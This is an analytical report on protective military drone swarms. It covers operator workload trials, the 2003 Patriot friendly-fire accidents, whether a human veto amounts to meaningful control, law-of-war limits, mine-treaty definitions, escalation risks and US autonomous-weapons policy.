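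To measure workload, the researchers had each commander wear a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured noise in the room. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking effort. The researchers added a figure for visual effort and combined all five into a workload score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

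Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable workload scores (3.1%) showed overload, and none showed underload. The overload came in bursts. One day, the plan was to launch all 91 real vehicles at once while important visitors watched. During the 35-minute visit, 16% of the scores showed overload, compared with less than 5% afterwards. Commanders normally let robots that are blocking one another resolve the problem on their own, but that day the commander stepped in early to keep the swarm moving, and the workload rose. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get simulated vehicles to respond.

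Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but the trials support a narrower claim. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The 103 different vehicles deployed over the whole shift on the visitors' day included simulated ones. The largest shift began with 140 real robots in the launch area, but two commanders divided the site between them. Other team members watched for safety problems and changed batteries.

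The workload scores are also approximate. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual effort, probably one of the largest components, with an average from a model of a different task, supervising a single aircraft. They had also trained the neural networks on that task. Stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort.

More importantly for a base commander, the study measured workload, but not how often the commanders overlooked a mistake or how fast they could stop one. Identification was also easy for the robots, because printed tags that their cameras could read stood in for people and bombs. Adams and colleagues accept that recognition errors in a real system could raise the workload.

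The commanders' comments are less reassuring than the averages. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles. It mixed real drones with simulated ones, and launching the wrong drone could have endangered the safety crew. The same commander said "We were flying blind" of a period when position data arrived at least 30 seconds late. An interceptor drone flying at 60 metres per second covers 1,800 metres in that time. In another shift, drones began falling out of the sky in high winds, and the commander could not order the others home until the data feed came back.

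### Experiments since 2025

Air traffic controllers manage only about a dozen aircraft at once despite extensive training, according to *The road forward with swarm systems*, an overview of the field. The OFFSET commanders could handle more vehicles because they mostly dealt with groups. An operator who must prevent each wrongful interception is more like an air traffic controller, who is responsible for every aircraft.

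Even a simple search demands a lot of the operator. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists what an operator needs to know when a swarm is looking for a target, but the list leaves out whether the target is the right one. The basic facts include the robots' positions, the target's position and the time left. From these the operator has to work out how far away the robots are, how many are near the target and where most of them have gathered.

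In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how changes in the number of drones affect workload. They showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their workload.

When the swarm shrank by two drones between clips, volunteers tended to report as much work as before or more, as though the effort carried over. Small increases felt easier than expected. This effect on workload disappeared with changes of eight or more drones, but accuracy fell after a sudden increase and rose after a sudden decrease. A base under attack would often see such jumps, because interceptors launch in groups and are destroyed when they hit something. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could detect a missing drone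 automatically, and that real operators would spend more time giving orders and handling unexpected problems. The volunteers were also untrained, so the result is a reason for caution about abrupt changes but doesn't establish a limit on swarm size.

Better equipment can help with some parts of the job. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people finished 19.4% faster when they steered a simulated swarm by moving their bodies than when they used an ordinary transmitter. The study found no difference in accuracy or total workload. In *FleetScape* (2026), six experienced pilots used a mixed-reality model of a building inspection with up to 15 simulated drones. The study found that the model supported their awareness of the situation and made it clearer when they were switching between manual and automatic control, a point of confusion that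 had contributed to a fatal accident two decades earlier.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Several official inquiries examined these accidents, which are the main historical evidence on how well people supervise an automated defence in combat.

The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software classified the Tornado, as it began to descend, as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not answer an automatic radio query to identify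 itself, probably because a power failure had disabled its equipment without the knowledge of its pilot and navigator. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement.

The crew could check little else. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

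The British inquiry criticised the training and the rules of engagement, and found that the software's criteria for recognising a missile were far too broad. Engineers had based the criteria on many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq, so part of the decisive mistake was made before the crew started work.

The second accident happened after commanders had tried to add a safeguard. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, describes how they left the software in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. When radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but because the software was in automatic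 mode, the system fired once a launcher was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where the software had predicted one, and its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and based on hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and may not have known they were shooting at an aircraft.

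Hawley examined the accidents for the Army soon after they happened. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) attributes them largely to automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. People with this bias watch less carefully and accept the machine's recommendations without thinking. Earlier tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this and relied too much on "rote drills", so Hawley does not put most of the blame on them. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

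Automation bias explains only part of what happened. The Patriot battery queried the Tornado and got no reply, which made the system's mistake look correct. In the second case, the officer misunderstood what an order would make the system do. A more sceptical crew might have prevented either accident, but the first crew would still have lacked good information, and the second a clear display of the firing mode.

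The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that few of the objects in the sky were hostile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the main campaign, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The two mistakes affected only about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of the 11 American engagements. A protective swarm has the same problem on an ordinary night, when most alerts are false.

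The board wrote that the Patriot's largely automatic procedure would be necessary against heavy missile attacks but did not fit this war. It recommended better identification equipment, more shared information and more operator control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because the Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas and none caused damage or deaths.

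Tighter control had a drawback too. After the second accident, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon to wait for approval, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect removed the Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles.

### Whether a veto amounts to control

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence system fires only if the operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Supporters of supervised weapons sometimes treat the two modes as nearly equivalent because a person can prevent any attack in both.

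Requiring the operator's approval for each interception is equivalent to giving the operator a veto only if the operator has time to judge every target. Suppose ten objects approach the air base, nine of them attackers and one a friendly patrol drone, and the operator has time to check four at random. Assume the operator always judges correctly and interceptors never miss. If each interception needs approval, the friendly drone is safe, but on average 5.4 attackers get through. If the operator has only a veto, the swarm stops all nine attackers but has a 60% chance of also destroying the friendly drone.

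Which outcome is better depends on what the tenth object is. It is worth losing a cheap drone to save a fuel store, but not worth accepting a 60% chance of shooting down a medical helicopter. A veto may therefore be enough for intercepting drones in closed airspace but far too weak where people might be among the targets.

An operator will often do worse than this example suggests. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching a system that nearly always works, and when something goes wrong, they need time to understand it before they can intervene usefully. An operator who sees only the swarm's label for each object also has no independent reason to reject that label.

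According to Hawley, the Pentagon has long required "positive human control" of automated air defences without defining it, and developers have claimed to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. With a badly trained crew, such a system is in effect fully automatic. In the 2007 report, Hawley sets a higher standard, under which soldiers decide for themselves whether to fire rather than simply going along with the machine.

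More human involvement is not always safer, as the Vincennes case showed. Hawley also warns that a saturation attack could overwhelm operators who distrust a system too much, and accepts near-autonomous operation for defending against such attacks.

The number of people at the console is weak evidence of whether a veto works. A base could test the veto by adding false tracks and friendly aircraft to its exercises and counting how many wrongful attacks its operators stop in time. The result would apply only to those crews and conditions. Hawley reports that after the Army changed its Patriot training, similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

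### Control before, during and after contact

A commander has the most time to think before activating a swarm, and can then limit the place, the duration and the type of target, for example by allowing interceptors to attack only small drones, inside the fence, for ten minutes. Limits on place and duration are fairly easy to enforce with a map and a clock. A limit on the type of target is harder to enforce because it depends on the classifier's accuracy, as the loss of the Tornado showed.

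A system's design affects how closely these limits can fit the situation. Verbruggen contrasts the Patriot with Aegis, the combat system on many US warships. Aegis commanders write a set of rules for each mission, and someone has to insert a physical key before a missile can launch. Patriot operators choose from several modes that the designers programmed, so they have less freedom to adapt the system. But flexible settings do not protect against a crew that misreads its screens, as happened on the Vincennes, an Aegis ship.

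Once the swarm is flying, the operator can narrow its area, change its tactic, call off a single interceptor or end the defence. To do any of these, the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the situation, a working link to the drones and enough time. A fast attack may leave less than half a minute for all ten targets. Under pressure, it is easier to order every drone to break off than to find the right one first, but that order also stops the interceptors that are chasing real attackers.

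After the link fails, the only human control left is the instructions people gave the swarm beforehand. Robots in the OFFSET trials routinely lost contact when buildings came between them and the base station. The right instruction depends on the swarm's job. An unarmed patrol can finish its circuit and fly home with its recordings. An interceptor could finish attacking a target the operator had already approved, but not accept new ones. A drone armed against people should stop firing, because nobody could tell it that someone had surrendered.

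An enemy can exploit either choice by jamming the link. If the interceptors stop when they lose contact, jamming disables the defence. If they continue to select targets, jamming lets the enemy choose when a supervised weapon becomes unsupervised. A short limit on how long they can continue reduces this danger but does not remove it. Anyone who approves a supervised swarm should therefore ask whether it would be acceptable without its supervisor.

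### The case for judgment before launch

Some experts think this last question is the only one that matters. Horowitz argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that people exercise control when they make an informed decision to use a weapon, and need not watch it afterwards. Horowitz worked in the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person in the loop.

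Horowitz's argument starts from weapons that armed forces already accept. A pilot who fires certain air-to-air missiles cannot call them back, but nobody concludes that they are outside human control. A commander authorised the mission, the pilot chose to fire, and both remain accountable. Better target-recognition software changes how a missile finds the enemy, but the commander and pilot still make the decision to attack. Horowitz also cites the Phalanx gun, which has protected ships for decades and which operators can switch to automatic when there are too many threats to handle. On this view, talk of a "loop" implies more continuous supervision than many ordinary weapons have ever had.

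This is a strong argument against treating a veto as essential. If an operator has no realistic chance of using the veto, it gives false reassurance, and careful limits and testing beforehand protect people better.

The objection is that a decision made beforehand is only as good as the forecast behind it. Such decisions led to the Tornado's destruction. Engineers had set the criteria, commanders had approved the rules, and the crew obeyed them. Horowitz relies on testing to reveal these faults, but tests had already revealed the Patriot's problem with classification, and the Army did not act on them adequately. The objection is stronger for swarms because, according to Verbruggen's analysis, testing each drone does not establish how the group will behave.

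A protective swarm also differs from a missile in how long after a human decision it may act. A missile usually hits or misses its target within minutes of someone's decision to fire. A swarm that guards a base all night may act on a decision made eight hours earlier, though a civilian aircraft has since changed its route or a crowd has gathered on the road. The commander can renew the decision every ten minutes, but that brings back the supervision the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

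Horowitz partly agrees. He argues that autonomous weapons are easier to use without weakening accountability on a "cleaner" battlefield, and that an autonomous tank would probably need much more oversight than a weapon that attacks ships or planes. By that standard, judgment before launch could be enough for a brief defence against drones in empty airspace. It is much less likely to be enough for a swarm that may use force against people near a public road, where the facts that make an attack lawful can change within seconds.

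A commander can be fully responsible for a swarm without being able to predict or stop it. Verbruggen asks whether it is fair to hold operators responsible when they are struggling to control the weapon. In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended punishing the officer, although the system had turned the officer's order to prepare into an order to fire.

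## Whether defensive and offensive swarms can be told apart

Armed forces keep all their duties under the law of war when they use a swarm to guard a base, even though they usually call such a swarm defensive, because Article 49 of the First Additional Protocol defines attacks to include defensive violence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this definition in its 2001 judgment against Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez. In a passage reproduced by Case Matrix Network, the judges held that whether an attack on civilians was unlawful does not depend on who used force first.

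Self-defence matters in a separate body of law, which governs whether a state may go to war. An invaded country may fight back, but its soldiers owe civilians the same care as the invader's. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but its basic rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds every state.

### How the rules apply to the four cases

Even before any fighting begins, Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The table shows how this review and the rules on attacks apply to the air base in wartime.

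| Case | Distinction | Proportionality and precautions | Weapon review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed patrol | Anyone who fires on the strength of its images must first verify the target | Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians in any military operation | Doubtful for a simple camera patrol; prudent if its data guide weapons |
| Jamming of drones | The target must be a military objective, which a lost delivery drone is not | Check who else uses the frequency and where disabled drones will fall | Required |
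| Interception of drones | The target must be a military objective, and the software must not mistake a civil aircraft for one | Weigh the harm from falling wreckage against the military value of stopping the drone | Required |
| Force against people or crewed vehicles | Spare civilians, the wounded and anyone who surrenders | Warn civilians if circumstances permit; call off the attack if the target proves not to be military | Required, and hardest to pass |

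Proportionality can forbid even a purely defensive shot. Suppose an attacking drone is heading for an empty stretch of runway, and an interceptor can reach it only above a busy public road. If the commander expects the wreckage to kill several motorists, and the drone would only leave a hole that engineers can fill in an hour, the interception is probably unlawful. The same interception may be lawful if the drone is heading for the fuel store.

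It is less clear which rules apply to jamming. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, explains that some rules limit every military operation, while others protect civilians only from "attacks", which involve violence. Jamming a quadcopter so that it lands in a field is arguably not violent, but if jamming makes a drone full of explosives fall on a road, the effects are violent and a careful commander would treat it as an attack. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) adds that much electronic warfare is difficult or impossible to aim at military objects alone, and that it can endanger people indirectly by disrupting navigation.

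Hospitals may have wider protection. In the Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict*, three legal scholars argue that even seizing a medical unit's equipment counts as attacking it. By the same reasoning, a swarm that jammed a field hospital's radios could break the law without any violence.

Under the Protocol, a person must also be treated as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. On the ordinary night described earlier, about ten of every eleven alerts at the air base were false, so a commander who let armed drones fire on every alert would know that most of their targets would be harmless. During a ground assault, most alerts might be real, but the drones would still have to spare a soldier who surrendered or a pilot who parachuted from a damaged aircraft.

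Weapon reviews are harder for swarms than for rifles because a swarm's software can change. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon able to rewrite its own programming in the field almost certainly could not undergo the legally required testing. Ordinary updates are a milder problem, but if one adds pickup trucks to a target list that previously held only drones, the old review no longer covers what the swarm can do. The Protocol does not prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish the results, so outsiders can seldom check whether a state has repeated its review.

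### Who is responsible for unlawful harm

If the swarm kills a civilian mechanic who was running for cover, several people may have contributed, including the engineer who trained the classifier, the official who approved the weapon, the commander who activated it and the operator who failed to stop it. SIPRI (2021) separates the responsibility of states from the criminal responsibility of individuals. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation even if no court can identify a guilty person.

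Convicting an individual is harder, because war crimes generally require intent, or at least serious disregard of the risk, and an operator who believed the software would spare civilians may have had neither. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol among a defence organisation's obligations. These articles require commanders to prevent breaches by their subordinates, and a commander can be liable for ignoring information that pointed to a coming breach. Because a drone is not a subordinate, the articles could apply to a commander who let a crew use a swarm carelessly, but probably not to one surprised by an unknown software fault.

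States in the CCW have agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but this does not identify who is responsible. The ICRC's requirement that commanders foresee every possible strike partly answers that question, because it makes launching a swarm unlawful if nobody can predict what the swarm will do. Test records would then be important evidence. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, and a commander who had read similar results about a swarm could hardly claim to be surprised by its mistakes after activating it beside a public road.

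### Five possible dividing lines

The law on attacks does not distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, so governments that want to treat them differently need another test. They could look at the user's purpose, the type of target, whether the weapon protects a fixed place, what triggers the use of force, or whether the drone carries a weapon.

Purpose distinguishes defensive from offensive swarms in clear cases, such as a base launching interceptors at thirty incoming drones or an army sending a swarm to open an invasion. It works badly when defending a country means attacking the invader's forces. In *Send In the Swarm*, a commentary for the Washington research institute CSIS, Jensen proposed helping Ukraine defend its territory by using swarms to attack Russian artillery and missile units. A swarm's purpose can also change during a flight, though an observer on the ground would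 still see the same aircraft. Lundgren and Wood give the example of missile-armed drones on a reconnaissance mission whose overseers switch them to striking after they find enemy positions.

The type of target is a better guide to how much danger civilians face. The ICRC notes that armed forces typically use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, which are military objectives by nature. A pickup truck becomes one only through its purpose or use, which a general target profile cannot capture well. Lundgren and Wood also consider machines more reliable at identifying vehicles and aircraft than at determining whether a person is a combatant. These are good reasons to treat a drone interceptor more leniently than an armed drone that targets people, as US policy partly does. But the type of target is a poor guide to whether a weapon is defensive. The Israeli Harpy attacks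 only radars, yet destroying an enemy's radars is a common way to begin an air offensive.

Lundgren and Wood think offensive and defensive weapons are generally difficult to separate, but they consider mobility a useful clue, because a weapon fixed to one place will often be defending that place. This clue works for a Phalanx gun bolted down beside a runway but works badly for drones, because all of them move. A patrol drone that flies for 30 minutes at 10 metres per second can travel 18 kilometres in a straight line, well into a neighbouring country if its base is near the border. Its commander can confine it with a software boundary but can also redraw that boundary in minutes. Drones may also protect something that moves, such as an advancing tank column. Interceptors above the column do the same job as interceptors above a base, but they also help the column invade.

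One possible test, based on the trigger, is whether the weapon responds only to an attack. The protective system on a tank easily passes because it fires only when a rocket or missile is already approaching. A swarm that fires when someone crosses a line also responds to another person's action, but that action may be harmless. If an occupying army draws the line through a village's fields, farmers walking to work will trigger the weapon.

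The easiest feature to inspect is whether the drone carries a weapon. This test correctly classifies a peacetime camera patrol that only alerts a guard as defensive. It fails for surveillance that supplies targets to other weapons, as in Gaza in 2021. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes tools that only help people decide, so an unarmed swarm could contribute to hundreds of strikes without falling under rules based on that definition. A drone without explosives can also destroy an aircraft by ramming it. Lundgren and Wood describe a similar case, in which an insurgent disables a self-driving car's collision avoidance and uses the car to batter the gates of a base.

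Software that serves several missions weakens all five tests. The program that spreads cameras evenly along a fence can also spread attack drones around a town. The Air Force's request for swarms from cargo aircraft combines reconnaissance with protection. An inspector could count the drones and their weapons and still not know what the next software update would make them do. Verbruggen argued in 2021 that most arms control treaties limit individual weapons, whereas the harm from a swarm comes from how its drones act together.

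The Protocol recognises purely defensive weapons in one narrow setting. Article 56 protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. It also forbids attacks on the weapons that guard them, provided those weapons are used only to respond to attacks on the site and are "capable only of repelling hostile action". A short-range gun beside a dam might qualify, but an interceptor swarm probably would not if its operators could send the same drones against a distant truck.

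Combining tests works better than using any one alone. Suppose an air base allows its swarm to attack only approaching uncrewed aircraft, only inside the fence, and only for ten minutes. An aggressor could still use such a swarm to protect the base from which it launched a war, but the drones themselves would endanger few civilians.

### A swarm that works like a minefield

The simplest armed swarm would wait behind a fence and attack whatever crossed it. As with a minefield, nobody would choose the victim. *Defending the Boundary*, Brehm's (2017) study of autonomous weapons that guard perimeters, quotes the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's observation that when killing is purely automatic, the victim is the only person who can be identified as the direct cause of death.

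The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, prohibits anti-personnel mines. It defines a mine as a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground or another surface, and to explode when a person or vehicle is present, comes near or touches it. An anti-personnel mine is one designed to be set off by a person and to incapacitate, injure or kill. A protocol to the CCW uses nearly the same definitions but covers only mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person. It restricts such mines without banning them all, and it binds the United States and Russia, which have not joined the Ottawa treaty.

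Whether a swarm meets these definitions depends on how its drones attack:

- A drone that patrols in the air and fires bullets is not a mine, because nobody places it on the ground and it does not explode.
- An explosive drone that an operator detonates is not a mine either, because the victim does not set it off.
- A drone designed to land beside a path and explode when its sensor detects a person probably is an anti-personnel mine.
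- A drone that waits on the ground, takes off when someone crosses a line and dives at them is a borderline case. The person's presence starts the attack, but the explosion happens somewhere else, and the treaty's authors were not thinking of mines that fly.

Whether a device counts as a mine depends more on what it does than on what it is called. According to the ICRC's *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (2025), some improvised bombs and very sensitive anti-vehicle mines can work as anti-personnel mines if a person can trigger them. The US military's law of war manual, which Brehm cites, similarly regulates any autonomous weapon that fits the definition of a mine as a mine. Drones that lay mines raise a simpler issue because, as Just Security points out, the treaty's ban covers the small anti-personnel mines dropped from quadcopters in Ukraine however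 they arrive.

The ICRC considers a mine an autonomous weapon, but an article in War on the Rocks argues that a tripwire mine is either on or off and selects nothing, whereas an anti-tank mine whose sensors pick out targets has a crude form of autonomy. If that is right, a swarm that attacks everything crossing a line has less autonomy than one that can recognise a soldier, but it is more dangerous to civilians, and a rule that covered only sophisticated weapons would not cover it.

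A swarm has some advantages over a minefield. Its owner can call the drones home, and their batteries run out in less than an hour, while a mine can kill decades after a war. But an armed drone that crashes may leave live explosives behind, and Verbruggen compares this danger to that of cluster munitions. Keeping 30 drones above the air base takes 1,440 flights a day. If one flight in a thousand left an unexploded drone on the ground, about 525 would accumulate in a year. The boundary may also exist only in software, with no fence or sign to warn people walking towards it.

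Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have recently left the Ottawa Treaty. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, though Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a Swedish defence research study from FOI, attributes Finland's decision above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. Finland now plans to acquire one million mines, according to Overton's *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026).

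Landmines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest toll since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The withdrawals from the Ottawa treaty show that some governments again want weapons that stop people at a border without a soldier choosing each target. The treaty no longer prevents the states that have left from using a swarm in this way. Sweden remains a member and interprets the treaty strictly, so classifying a waiting drone as a mine could make it illegal for Sweden even to own one.

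### Migrants, protesters and trespassers

Outside armed conflict, the law of war does not apply, and human rights law sets a much stricter limit on killing. Guards may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Crossing a border illegally or cutting a military fence does not meet that standard, and neither does damaging a parked aircraft, unless the damage endangers someone.

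Brehm explains that soldiers in war may attack enemy combatants because of the group they belong to, which leaves some room for weapons that identify targets by category. In law enforcement, the person using force has to justify it by what the individual is doing. Brehm concludes that human rights law leaves extremely little scope for autonomous weapons, and that a person must be actively engaged in every use of force outside combat. This would also rule out a drone that automatically sprayed tear gas at a crowd, even though tear gas is rarely lethal.

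Suppose that in peacetime the air base's cameras detect 40 people near the fence at night. They might be lost migrants, or protesters planning to sit on the runway. Unarmed patrol drones could guide guards to them, or medics if someone is hurt, but the recordings would raise the same privacy problems as any constant surveillance. Armed drones could not lawfully play any automatic role in this situation. Jamming or ramming a protester's camera drone involves less serious force, but the base would still need legal authority and would have to consider anyone standing underneath.

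Automatic force at a border has a precedent in Europe. East Germany placed mines and automatic firing devices along parts of its border to stop its own citizens from leaving. After reunification, German courts convicted senior East German officials over deaths there. In 2001, the European Court of Human Rights found that the convictions did not violate the European Convention, and it criticised the devices for their automatic and indiscriminate effect. Officials could therefore be guilty of killings even when no guard had fired.

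War does not remove all of these limits. If hungry civilians break into a base's food store during a conflict, the guards who respond are enforcing the law, even if enemy soldiers are attacking another gate at the same time. Brehm therefore wants people to keep enough control to decide in time which law applies and adjust the operation. A swarm set to treat everyone inside the fence as an enemy cannot tell these two situations apart. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun reportedly relied on the same assumption.

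Diplomats have mostly discussed autonomous weapons for use in war. The CCW talks are limited to that use, and the ICRC leaves law enforcement out of its paper on the subject. A state could accept every limit those discussions produce and still have no international rule specific to armed border swarms in peacetime, only its general human rights obligations.

### Deterrence, attack and escalation

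Military analysts also disagree about whether protective swarms would make war less likely. Supporters expect these swarms to deter attacks, because an enemy has less reason to launch 100 drones if nearly all of them will fail. Interceptors can also save people near the target, and drones with cameras can patrol a fence so that guards don't have to walk it under fire. Fink and Westlake urge NATO to adopt swarms quickly because Ukraine already uses them. It is easier to test whether swarms save lives than whether they deter attacks, since analysts can count the drones that a base stops but can rarely find out why an enemy did not attack.

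Critics reply that the same technology can help an attacker, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Jensen, who supports swarms. In *Send In the Swarm*, Jensen called them a "low-cost, low-risk" way to help Ukraine defend itself while limiting escalation. But *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026), a CSIS report published in October, argues that they "can restore the offense". Cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather troops in one place, which an army usually has to do before a large attack. The report says swarms can overcome this problem if commanders have a clear plan for using them. It considers how US forces could use swarms in the South China Sea, the Baltics and Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

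Jensen, a self-described "shameless swarming enthusiast" in *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative* (2023), may be too optimistic in predicting that swarms will help armies manoeuvre again. Rivero (2026), in *The Illusion of the Drone Dome*, argues that armies will regain the ability to manoeuvre through the way they use their forces rather than through technology. *Achieving Breakthrough* (Dougherty, 2026) compares the problem to 1914, when armies built to move were digging trenches within months. Jensen also says success depends on a plan, so the disagreement with Rivero is partly about how much swarms contribute. Even a modest contribution would matter for whether protective swarms count as defensive, because interceptors that shield a base from drones could also shield troops gathering for an invasion.

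Offensive weapons can also serve defence. Geopolitical Monitor describes an idea for the US Navy to "mine" the Taiwan Strait with explosive attack drones, which would dive at Chinese ships during an invasion. The drones would act much like a defensive minefield, but China's planners would still have to consider that the same drones could attack ships in port.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more may depend on technical details that an opponent cannot easily see. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates a battle between an attacking and a defending swarm. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm was as effective as one 10 to 100 times larger, so 50 attackers could match 500 or more. The range the defenders need probably depends on how far the attackers stay from them. The result applies only to the simulated scenario, but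 it suggests that a small change in range could make a useful defence nearly useless.

This uncertainty contributes to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbour feel less safe. Bell warns that fully autonomous weapons increase the risk of misinterpretation, and that one unexpected decision by software could provoke a counterattack or a diplomatic crisis. Bell expects swarms with a human in the loop to carry a smaller risk. Suppose two hostile states have air bases 15 kilometres apart across a border. Interceptors flying at 60 metres per second could cross that distance in just over four minutes, if their batteries lasted. A commander who sees dozens of them take off has little time to find out whether they are chasing a stray drone or attacking the runway.

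However, a base without interceptors may be more dangerous in a crisis. If it can only stop drones by bombing the place they come from, it has to strike across the border and will probably kill people. Interceptors that destroy the drones above the base's own runway give both governments more time to talk. This advantage is greatest if the interceptors cannot cross the border by themselves and the neighbour can verify this.

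## National rules for protective swarms

Apart from the law of war, most rules on whether armed forces may use a protective swarm are national, and the most detailed public ones are American. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. In FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Horowitz called the 2012 version "in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapon systems".

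### Status of the American directive

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the newest one that outsiders can read. *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, still dates 3000.09 to 25 January 2023. However, the latest entries in that version of the list are from June, so it doesn't show whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The Pentagon may also have finished a revision without releasing it.

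The White House memorandum suggests what a future version of the directive might require. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllable means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. A swarm whose operator can recall the interceptors would probably qualify, while one that kept choosing targets after losing its radio link might not. The memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central standard in the existing directive, so it is unclear whether a future version would keep it.

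The memorandum also orders an annual review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews suit swarms, whose software can change in weeks, but they also make it easier to loosen a rule without much public attention.

In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline, doubted that officials had properly analysed the risks to American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Gallego also warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an accident, and that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause one. Losing access is a realistic worry for base defence, because many of the bases that need protection are on another country's land.

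### Senior review and its exemptions

The directive sets out how to approve weapons that select and engage targets without an operator. It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, although the Congressional Research Service notes that a number of news reports have said it does. It also does not require a person in the loop. A defence official told NOTUS in June 2026, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but this misdescribes the text.

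For some autonomous weapons, the directive requires approval from three senior officials at each of two stages. Before formal development, the Department of Defense's under secretaries for policy and for research must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

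At the first stage, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second stage, they check that the weapon has met these requirements in realistic tests, that operators can understand the controls, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers must review the weapon at both stages.

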